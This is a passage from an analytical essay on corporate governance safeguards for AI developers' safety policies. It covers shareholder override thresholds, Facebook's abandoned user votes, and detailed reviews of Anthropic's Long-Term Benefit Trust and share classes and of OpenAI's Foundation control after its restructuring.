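The main argument against a shareholder override is that the shareholders stand to profit from the release. An override also creates another way to remove the consent rule, possibly an easier one. Böckenförde advises constitution drafters who allow several amendment procedures to consider who chooses which one is used. In France, the president decides whether a government amendment goes to a referendum or to a joint sitting of parliament. A board with the same choice would ask whichever body seemed more likely to agree.

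In Delaware, the override would have to be part of the terms of the trust's share. Otherwise, removing the veto would harm the share's special rights, and the trust would get a class vote. If the terms say from the start that an 85 per cent shareholder vote can override the veto, using the override probably doesn't change those rights. The same reasoning let Mary's Gone Crackers convert its preferred shares.

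A narrower override would reduce the conflict of interest. A large shareholder majority could dismiss the trustees but not change the veto, and the safety committee would choose the new trustees. Shareholders could then act if the trust stopped functioning, but they couldn't install compliant trustees. The trust deed would need matching terms.

### How Facebook's users lost their vote

Any vote of this kind needs a rule about people who don't vote. Facebook's rule about non-voters decided the outcome when its users tried to keep their say over its policies.

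In February 2009, after a change to its terms of use caused protests, Facebook invited users to vote on its governing documents. It promised to be bound by the result if more than 30 per cent of active registered users voted (Facebook 2009). The process did not cover decisions about products. For later changes, 7,000 comments on a proposal would trigger a vote. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain quotes the clause that set this threshold in *E Pluribus Facebook*, published by openDemocracy.

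Facebook held three votes:

| Vote | Users | Needed to bind | Turnout | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | Nearly three-quarters for the new documents |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | Over 270 million | 342,632 | 87 per cent for the existing documents |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | Over 300 million | 668,872 | 88 per cent for the existing documents |

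Facebook's last user vote was on a proposal that included abolishing such votes. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the reason was that the 7,000-comment trigger for a vote had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. The company would keep a seven-day comment period, which let users advise on changes but not refuse them. Users cast 589,141 votes for the existing documents and 79,731 for the new ones, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012), but turnout would have had to be about 450 times as high to bind the company. Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted its proposal, as Schrage announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012).

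This consent rule covered its own repeal, so it would have passed the test that Hungary's clause failed. It failed because the decision went back to Facebook if the vote missed its quorum, so every user who didn't vote helped the company.

Facebook also decided how to apply the quorum. Turnout in the first vote fell far short of it too, but users had approved the new documents, and the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that the company would ignore the threshold and accept the result. In June 2012 users rejected the proposal, and Facebook adopted it anyway, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook adopted the documents it had proposed after all three votes.

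*Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (Ortutay, 2009) reported that, after the 2009 vote, Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the threshold. But the threshold stayed at 30 per cent, and as the site grew, the number of voters needed rose from 60 million to 300 million. It still took only 7,000 comments to trigger a vote, so users could easily force a vote but had almost no chance of winning a binding one.

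If a low turnout had instead meant no change, Facebook might never have been able to update its terms. Having no quorum is also risky. Böckenförde notes that Botswana approved constitutional amendments in 2001 on a turnout below 5 per cent. A company that gives a large group a vote should base the quorum on how many people actually take part, and let someone other than the board set it.

### The arithmetic of an override vote

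How hard an override threshold is to reach depends on who holds the votes. Suppose the founders and early investors hold 50.1 million of the example company's 100 million votes and always vote together. To reach 75 per cent, they need another 24.9 million votes, which is 49.9 per cent of the remaining 49.9 million. To reach 85 per cent, they need another 34.9 million, or 69.9 per cent of the remaining votes.

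A group with a share *g* of the votes needs (*t* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) of the remaining votes to meet a threshold *t*. The charter could instead exclude the group's votes and apply the threshold only to the other shareholders. The table shows how many of the other shareholders' votes each method requires.

| Group's votes | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes | 75% without the group | 85% without the group |
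| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 55 million of 80 (68.8%) | 65 million of 80 (81.3%) | 60 million | 68 million |
| 45 million | 30 million of 55 (54.5%) | 40 million of 55 (72.7%) | 41.3 million | 46.8 million |
| 50.1 million | 24.9 million of 49.9 (49.9%) | 34.9 million of 49.9 (69.9%) | 37.4 million | 42.4 million |
| 70 million | 5 million of 30 (16.7%) | 15 million of 30 (50%) | 22.5 million | 25.5 million |

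If a group with 50.1 per cent of the votes supports an override, a 75 per cent threshold requires only about half of the remaining votes. Excluding that group's votes raises the requirement to three-quarters of the rest, but it also lets a small minority block the override. Holders of about 12.5 million votes could do so, compared with just over 25 million if everyone's votes counted.

The charter also has to specify whose votes to exclude. A founder could spread shares among relatives and friendly funds, so the exclusion should cover anyone with more than, say, 5 per cent of the votes, and anyone acting with them. This also protects against new share issues. If the company issued 100 million new votes to a friendly investor, the investor and the original group would hold 150.1 million of 200 million votes, just over 75 per cent, but the new votes wouldn't count because the investor would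 be over the 5 per cent limit.

Turnout also changes the result. Suppose the whole group votes but only 60 per cent of the other votes, about 29.9 million, are cast. If the threshold is 75 per cent of all outstanding votes, the group still needs 24.9 million of those, or 83 per cent. If it is 75 per cent of the votes cast, the group needs only 9.9 million, or 33 per cent.

Counting all outstanding votes is therefore safer for the trust, but it can make an override impossible. The oil refiner Phillips 66 proposed a charter amendment that won more than 98 per cent of the votes cast but failed because it needed 80 per cent of all outstanding shares. Hirst, in *Frozen Charters*, blames a 2012 New York Stock Exchange policy that stopped brokers from voting on such amendments without instructions from their clients. Clients had given no instructions for 16 per cent of Phillips 66's shares. Hirst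 estimates that the policy left 13 to 15 per cent of US corporations unable to amend part of their charters.

Companies still struggle to get enough votes to change their own rules. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that only 57 per cent of management proposals to remove supermajority rules passed in the first half of 2026, although all but one had the support of a majority of outstanding shares. Even a simple majority of outstanding shares can be hard to get when many shareholders don't vote. In December 2025 the cinema chain AMC (2025) reported that an amendment had failed with 90.3 per cent of the votes cast, because those votes came to only 32.1 per cent of the outstanding shares.

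An AI developer with a few large investors can expect much higher turnout. If it later sells shares to the public, the same threshold may become impossible to meet, so the company should recalculate what an override requires whenever its ownership changes. Changing the threshold should require the trust's consent, as it will if the threshold is in article 12.

### Waiting periods, elections and expiry dates

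Some procedures slow a change without giving anyone a permanent veto. Several countries, including Italy and Jamaica, require their parliaments to pass an amendment twice, usually about three months apart. Others require a general election between the two votes. Böckenförde describes constitutions that let a larger majority act faster. Finland's parliament can amend the constitution with five-sixths of the votes in one session, or with two-thirds in two successive parliaments. Bulgaria accepts three-quarters at once, or two-thirds in each of two votes held two to five months apart.

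The example company could copy this idea. A loosening with all three consents would take effect at once. If only the board and one other body agreed, the loosening would have to wait a year and pass again. This would weaken the other two bodies' vetoes, but neither could block a correction forever on its own.

A waiting period works only if people use the time. Trustees can sue, staff can object and legislators can notice, provided that the company announces the proposal at the start. The directors could also propose a loosening every January so that they always had one ready, so an approval should lapse if the company doesn't use it within a few months. Albania bars parliament from adopting an amendment within a year of rejecting one on the same topic, and a similar rule would stop a board from asking the trust again every month until the trust gave in.

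An election between two votes protects people only if they can vote in it. Citizens elect parliaments, but shareholders elect most boards and may want the looser policy. Böckenförde notes that parliaments usually wait until near the end of their term to propose an amendment that would trigger an early election. A board could likewise hold its first vote a week before the annual shareholder meeting and its second a week after, so the charter should also set a minimum time between the two votes.

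An expiry date is the most direct answer to Jefferson, since later boards and shareholders decide whether to renew the rule. But if renewal needs a board vote, the four directors can remove the rule by waiting for it to expire and refusing to renew it. A consent rule written for today's models would then end just as the company built more dangerous ones. Expiry dates suit temporary exceptions better, because the stricter rule returns when the exception expires.

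### Who decides whether a change is a loosening

An asymmetric rule lets one body tighten the policy but requires every body's consent to loosen it. Clause 9, for example, let the board tighten the policy alone. Such a rule speeds up new safeguards, but it gives the board a reason to call every change a tightening or, more plausibly, a clarification.

California's legislature tried this in 1990. Two years earlier the state's voters had passed Proposition 103, which cut many insurance rates by at least 20 per cent and required an elected commissioner to approve later changes before insurers could use them. The legislature could amend the measure without the voters' approval only "to further its purposes". It then voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, which pays out when someone fails to meet an obligation, from the rate cut and the approval requirement. The legislature stated in the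 new law that the change furthered the purpose of Proposition 103 by "clarifying" how the measure applied to surety insurance.

The group that drafted Proposition 103 joined a lawsuit challenging the exemption. In *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court held the exemption invalid and called it "an alteration rather than a clarification". The insurance code had clearly covered surety insurance before 1988, and Proposition 103 hadn't changed which types of insurance the code covered, so there was nothing to clarify. An insurer also argued that the exemption would free the commissioner to concentrate on other insurance, but the court replied that the voters had deliberately given the commissioner more work.

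The court presumed that the exemption was valid and would have upheld it on any reasonable reading that furthered the measure's purposes, but it refused to accept the legislature's own label. The judges reasoned that if courts did that, people who drafted future measures might give the legislature no power to amend them, and then nobody could fix even small errors without another public vote.

A company can't count on getting such a ruling in time. Surety insurers were formally exempt for five years. The example company's directors might issue a note saying that, "for clarity", substantial help with a biological weapon doesn't include information that anyone could find in a library. If a model can assemble that information into a working plan, the note could permit a release that clause 4 forbids.

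Three more paragraphs in article 12 would deal with this:

> (16) A change loosens the safety policy if it allows anything that the policy forbade, even if it also tightens the policy, and whatever the company calls it.
>
> (17) The company gives the trust and the committee 30 days' notice of every change to the safety policy, including one it calls a clarification or a correction. A change that tightens the policy may take effect during those 30 days.
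>
> (18) The board, the trust and the committee may each tighten the safety policy alone for up to a year. The tightening then lapses unless the board makes it permanent, and the lapse does not count as a loosening. The trust and the committee may not renew a tightening without the board's agreement.

Paragraph (16) tests a change by comparing what the policy allows before and after it, rather than by debating its purpose. The California exemption would have failed this test because it let surety insurers use new rates without approval. Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" would also have failed, even though Meta widened its risk thresholds in the same edition. A company that wants to loosen some parts of its policy and tighten others can put the changes in separate proposals and adopt the tightening immediately.

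Paragraph (17) stops the board from avoiding scrutiny by deciding privately that a change isn't a loosening. Sierra Leone's constitution instead prevents hidden changes by requiring any Act of Parliament that alters it to do so "in express terms". Under article 12, the board proposes how to label a change, but an objection from the trust or the committee suspends the change. The board then has to go to court if it wants to defend its label, and it can't release the model in the meantime.

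Under asymmetric rules, directors may decide not to try a new safeguard because they can't reverse it without the consent of two other bodies. Paragraph (18) therefore allows a temporary tightening, which lets them test the safeguard for a year. The committee can also use a temporary tightening to act quickly on a danger that the board has ignored, but it can't keep adding restrictions until the company is unable to release anything.

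## Checking Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Like the example company, it is a Delaware corporation with a seven-seat board, a published safety policy and a trust that holds one special share. The trust elects most of the directors, but it doesn't appear to have a veto over the safety policy.

### Who approves changes to the safety policy

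Anthropic calls its safety policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2023 and 2024 editions, the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes, but it can approve them even if every trustee objects. Anthropic has revised the policy several times, so anyone relying on this rule should check the current edition.

Under that wording, the trust's consent is not required, so there is no consent rule to remove. Four directors at Anthropic would therefore need only one vote to make the kind of change that took the four directors at the example company two votes, when they loosened clause 4.

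The duty to consult isn't protected from removal either. It is part of a policy that the board can amend, so the directors could consult the trustees about deleting it and then delete it over their objections.

Reports on Anthropic's stock-market filings also describe a trust without a veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on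 such questions.

The summary of *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, states that the trust can stop company decisions. This is compatible with the other accounts if the trust does so through the directors it elects.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Both are directors of Anthropic, so the committee, unlike the example company's safety committee, doesn't give outsiders a say.

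### The trust and its Class T share

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and called it the Long-Term Benefit Committee. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter in 2023 to create Class T, a new class of stock for the trust alone. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

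Class T gives the trust the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The trust's share of the board grew in stages, from one director out of five to a majority. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of the seven, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The three lawyers helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they are well informed about it but not neutral.

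### What the trust can do without a veto

Suppose four of Anthropic's directors vote on Monday to loosen the safety policy, and the trustees object. At the example company, article 12 would make the vote ineffective. At Anthropic, the looser policy would apply at once, and the trust could then remove the directors it had elected and choose others who would restore the old text. That remedy works well if no harm has been done in the meantime, but if the company has already released a dangerous model, new directors may not be able to undo the harm.

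Power over directors has advantages over a veto. It applies to every decision the board makes, including ones no drafter foresaw. The directors can't escape it by calling a change a clarification, since the trust can remove them for that too. They also know before they vote that the trust can replace them. The trust's power makes the duty to consult more useful than it would be at the example company, because the trustees learn of a change while they still have time to act.

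The disadvantage is that the trustees must persuade or replace directors, whereas a body with a veto only has to refuse consent. The directors they elect don't have to follow their instructions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance several interests, and they may honestly conclude that a looser policy is right.

The trust also has to fill its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties if he was a director without a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had opposed a looser policy and the other three had supported it, the looser policy would have passed.

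The listed company's terms may create a similar problem. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. If someone outside the trust gives that approval, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, and three directors voting together would still need a fourth for a majority. The trust's power over the board therefore depends heavily on whether the employees, the founders or someone else gives the approval, and on what happens to the seat if they refuse.

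### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their successors by majority vote, so the directors cannot fill the trust with allies the way the four directors filled the safety committee.

The trustees must still consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments, according to Morley and colleagues, and Zinner reports that they give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL. The company can use the consultation and notice to argue with the trustees, but neither gives it a right to overrule them.

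Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew without limit. Anthropic's lawyers present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other often. The short terms also let a majority drop a dissenting colleague within a year without proving misconduct. The example company's committee members have more protection because each serves a single six-year term.

In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

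In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That criticism is fair if the trustees have to judge technical evidence about a model, but weaker if their main job is to pick directors, which calls for judgment about people. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

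### The override that Anthropic announced in 2023

When Anthropic announced the trust, it also announced that shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make amendments that materially alter the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree.
- The trustees and the directors agree, but only until the trust gains the power to elect most of the board.
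- A supermajority of the shareholders agrees, whatever the trustees think.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because, without it, the trustees and directors could rewrite the arrangement with no outside check once the trust elects most of the directors. The trust now has the power to elect that majority, so this route should have closed.

The third route is the override, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". Anthropic wanted one because the trust was an experiment, and people rarely design something like this correctly the first time. It also wanted the trust to be hard to undo when the stakes were high. It tried to meet both aims by raising the required majority as the trust's power grew, since by then it would have more experience and less need to adjust the design. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects the shareholders' interests.

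These reasons were stronger in 2023 than they are now. Anthropic has had three years to find mistakes in the design, and its models are far more capable. By its own argument, the override should now be harder to use than it was at the start.

### The thresholds in the older charter

Anthropic's announcement didn't say how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and reported the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024).

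Shareholders with 75 per cent of the voting power had to agree to a change in the trust's position in the charter. This threshold later rose to 85 per cent. Each threshold had an alternative based on separate votes of the founders' shares and the preferred investors' shares. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that the 75 per cent stage ended in November 2025, and that the count of voting power excluded non-voting preferred shares and Class T shares.

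The alternative route to removing the trust matters as much as the 75 per cent threshold. If the founders and the preferred investors all wanted to remove the trust but together held only 60 per cent of the votes, they would fail the 75 per cent test but might still succeed by the other route. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" would be odd and misleading if it referred to this clause, but acknowledged that it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

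The charter also required at least 75 per cent of the board to approve such a change, which means four directors on a board of five and six on a board of seven. If the requirement still applies, any two of the trust's four directors could block an amendment to the charter, even if the other five directors supported it. Section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's company law would also stop a smaller majority from lowering the requirement first.

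Stein-Perlman had earlier argued that the trust might be powerless, and the charter did little to settle whether it was. The figures were useful, and the absence of anything worse was a small positive sign. But most of the answers were in the trust agreement, which was secret at the time. It was also unclear who held each kind of share, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could reach 75 or 85 per cent.

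An override can weaken the trust even if nobody uses it. Trustees who know that a few large shareholders could remove their powers may avoid decisions those shareholders would dislike.

### The 2026 charter and the trust agreement

In September 2026, while preparing to list its shares, Anthropic amended its charter again and turned the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one. In this version, loops found no clause that let the other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes.

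Stein-Perlman had noticed something similar in the 2024 charter. On one reading, Class T would last until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not disempower the trust before then. That seemed to conflict with the clause on thresholds, so Stein-Perlman suspected this reading was wrong and set it aside.

If the trust really must consent, the method that Mary's Gone Crackers used on its preferred shares would not work at Anthropic.

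But the consent comes from whoever controls the trust, and the trust agreement decides who that is. Since loops found no override in the charter, the post concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement. In that case, shareholders might remove the trust in two steps:

1. A large enough majority amends the trust agreement without the trustees' consent, so that the shareholders can choose the trustees.
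2. The new trustees agree to convert the Class T share, and the other classes approve.

The consent requirement in the charter would remain unchanged until the trust itself consented. Whether step 1 is possible depends on what the override can change. Morley and colleagues describe it as covering amendments to the trust as well as to its rights, which suggests that step 1 is possible. They also wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the other main agreements all use the same amendment procedures. If so, the 2026 charter may contain an overlooked version of the override, or Anthropic may have moved it.

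Anthropic disclosed this weakness, unlike the gap in clause 9, and chose to accept it. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that judged Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but noted that investors can terminate it by a supermajority.

### The share classes after the listing

The listing changed who has the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock:

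| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
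| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

The single Class F share gives the founders a majority on almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute that majority. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, whereas Class T has no expiry date.

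The founders also have votes through their Class A shares. Each owns about 240 million, and together they own nearly 1.7 billion. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but giving away shares doesn't always transfer the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the exhibits to the registration statement include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares belonging to two charities.

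The risk that large investors would override the trust to protect their profits, a reasonable worry before the listing, is now smaller. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, but both hold Class N stock, which has no general vote.

The founders matter much more. If an override counts general votes and includes Class F, nobody can reach 75 or 85 per cent without them, so they can protect the trust from every other shareholder. But they also start with 50.1 per cent of the votes and would need only about half of the rest to reach 75 per cent, with their own Class A shares counting towards that half. Creating Class F would then have made an override easier for the founders without changing the threshold, much as Wesco's new notes changed a two-thirds vote.

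A charter could prevent this by leaving Class F out of the count, as the older charter left out Class T. The founders would then have only their Class A votes. Once Class F ends, low turnout among public shareholders could instead make an 85 per cent override impossible.

### The employees' shares

Class E shares give employees a vote but carry no financial stake. Popular AI describes these votes as covering "specified protections". Mowshowitz goes further, concluding that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

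If Mowshowitz is right, the override now depends on two groups who work at the company rather than on a general supermajority of investors. That could be an effective check, because many people join Anthropic out of concern for safety, and thousands of employees are harder to pressure than four trustees. If the additional approval Zinner mentions is an employee vote on one of the trust's directors, it would also give staff some influence over the board.

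But management could change who holds Class E shares over several years through hiring and dismissals, without amending any document. Rijo reports that the shares also disappear if their holder goes to work for a rival. Employees who leave in protest for another AI developer would therefore lose their votes. Employees who own other Anthropic stock may also profit from a looser policy, even though Class E shares pay them nothing.

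### Amendments, mergers and transfers of a model

Four directors and the founders' Class F share could together pass an ordinary charter amendment. To take away the trust's right to elect directors, they would also need the trust's class vote under section 242(b)(2), unless the terms of its share already allow an override.

That class vote doesn't extend to mergers, and Anthropic's registration statement describes Class T as having no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Unless another clause gives the trust a veto, a merger or a move to Nevada needs only the board's approval and the Class F share's vote.

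The trust can still act through the directors it elects, because a merger needs the board's approval. It could remove any directors who supported a merger into a company without a trust, if it learned of the plan in time. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power. Five days is very little time for trustees with other full-time jobs to take legal advice, meet, dismiss directors and find new ones.

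The September 2026 charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Paragraph (9) of the example company's article 12 goes further and requires the trust's consent.

The registration statement also provides for a future without Class T. KSL reports that, according to the filing, such provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone who didn't share Anthropic's mission obtained the stock, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But those provisions would let a board decide that a looser safety policy struck the right balance.

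Anthropic (2026) plans to publish its Public Benefit Report every year, and the 2026 edition ends with a commentary from the trust. Trustees who had objected to a looser policy could say so in the next commentary, though probably months after the change.

### Which amendment terms are public

On 7 October 2026, when loops called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, outsiders could not read it. Anthropic filed it 19 days later. Rijo lists the charter and bylaws as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 of the registration statement, and the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The filing answers the critics' main complaint, and anyone can now check the terms without paying Delaware for a copy.

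The powers to elect directors, the founders' 50.1 per cent and the length of the trustees' terms are well reported. The 75 and 85 per cent thresholds are public too, but they come from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced. The old alternative to them relied on preferred shares, which aren't among the five classes of the listed company, so that part at least has probably changed. Four points need checking against the exhibits before anyone relies on the trust:

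- the majority that can now change the trust agreement or the Class T share without the trustees;
- whether Class F and Class E count towards that majority;
- who gives the additional approval for one of the trust's directors;
- whether the charter authorises only one Class T share, or lets the company issue more.

Anthropic could fix the gap in its safety policy more easily than most listed companies could. It could amend the terms of the Class T share to include a right to refuse any loosening of the policy. A company with scattered shareholders might struggle to get enough votes for such a change, as AMC did with a different amendment. Anthropic's founders can supply a majority of the general votes themselves, so the amendment would mainly need their support and the board's.

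In this table, "unknown" means that the answer depends on the exact wording of the listed company's charter or trust agreement.

| Step | Anthropic's provision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require the trust's consent to a looser policy | The board approves changes after consulting the trust, under the 2023 and 2024 editions | Fails |
| Make that rule protect itself | The duty to consult is in a policy that the board can amend | Fails |
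| Put the trust's powers where the board can't change them alone | The charter gives Class T the right to elect four of seven directors | Holds for the power over directors. The trust has no known policy veto to protect. |
| Block conversion of the trust's share | The September 2026 charter required the trust's consent | Held before the listing, unknown now |
| Block a merger or a move to another state | The board and the Class F share can approve one | Holds only if the trust's directors refuse. A separate veto is unknown. |
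| Block the transfer of a model to a company with no policy | The September 2026 charter gave the trust advance notice | Fails, because notice is not consent |
| Stop the board from choosing the trustees | Trustees elect their successors after consulting the company | Holds |
| Let the trust choose its directors freely | One of its four seats needs an additional approval | Holds for three seats, unknown for the fourth |
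| Make the override hard to use | Older charters required 75%, then 85%, or separate votes of founders and preferred investors | Unknown, including whether the founders' 50.1% counts |

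## Checking OpenAI's arrangement and who can enforce it

OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, a power that Anthropic's trust doesn't appear to have. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024 the nonprofit's board proposed giving up that control, but dropped the proposal after two state attorneys general became involved.

### How the nonprofit kept control

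OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit ran the whole enterprise. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do this but couldn't make its decision last. Stokel-Walker recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety.

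In December 2024 the board announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business alone. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. A nonprofit veto would not have stopped this plan, because the nonprofit's own board proposed it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could object because they supervise charities. Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and Bonta was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it attributed to talks with both offices and with civic leaders. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the decision to the attorneys general's "engagement and prompting".

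Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that includes a former OpenAI employee, objected that under the new plan the company's directors would still not have to put the mission first unless the charter required it. The final deal met this objection only for decisions about safety and security.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

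| Right | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the business | The nonprofit | The company | The company |
| Choose the company's directors | The nonprofit | The shareholders | The Foundation |
| Stop a release for safety reasons | The nonprofit | The company | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Put the mission before profit | Always | Not required | Required for safety and security decisions |

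Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the result as continuity, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control". Not For Private Gain considered the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but a downgrade from the old structure.

### Who elects the directors

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds Class N. The board can also remove them.

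Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and they can't choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they could still use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

Shareholders other than the Foundation would struggle to use the removal power today. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26 per cent for the Foundation, about 27 per cent for Microsoft and 47 per cent for employees and other investors. If votes follow those stakes and the Foundation objects, a removal would need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or 90 per cent of the other shareholders' votes. Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation.

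This protection would weaken if the Foundation sold its ordinary shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all of its ordinary shares and still control the board through its Class N shares. But the buyers of the ordinary shares could then vote to remove directors the Foundation had appointed.

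### What the company can't change without the Foundation

The California agreement quotes a list from the company's charter. While the Foundation holds Class N, the company needs its written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of the charter, which states the mission;
- agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that charters usually define to include a sale of the company by merger, or sell material assets;
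- issue more Class N shares;
- create shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- change the charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N.

Under the last item, the company also needs the Foundation's approval to remove items from the list. For example, if the company wanted to issue Class N shares to a friendly investor, it might first try to delete the item that forbids this. The deletion would take a right away from the holder of Class N, so the Foundation would have to approve it too. Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's company law would probably also give the Foundation a class vote on the deletion.

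The drafters also named mergers, avoiding the omission that left Warner's and Juniper's investors without a vote, but they did not name conversion into a company of another state. If OpenAI moved to Nevada and the new charter weakened Class N, the Foundation would have to rely on the words "or otherwise", which a Delaware court has read narrowly before. The Foundation could also appoint directors who would refuse to propose the move.

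According to Not For Private Gain, Article III also requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. An OpenAI director who voted for a looser safeguard because it would raise profits would be breaking the charter, and the company can't remove that rule without the Foundation's consent. Anthropic's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests.

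### When the Foundation itself agrees

All these rights end if the Foundation gives up Class N, and the agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. California's protection against a bad decision is advance warning. The Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of Class N;
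- moving either headquarters out of California.

Surrendering the Class N shares isn't on this list. The Attorney General would argue that a surrender is a change of control, and would probably be right, but the Foundation could answer that it wasn't amending or selling anything. Listing surrender explicitly would have avoided the argument. Delaware's terms may cover a surrender, because they require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

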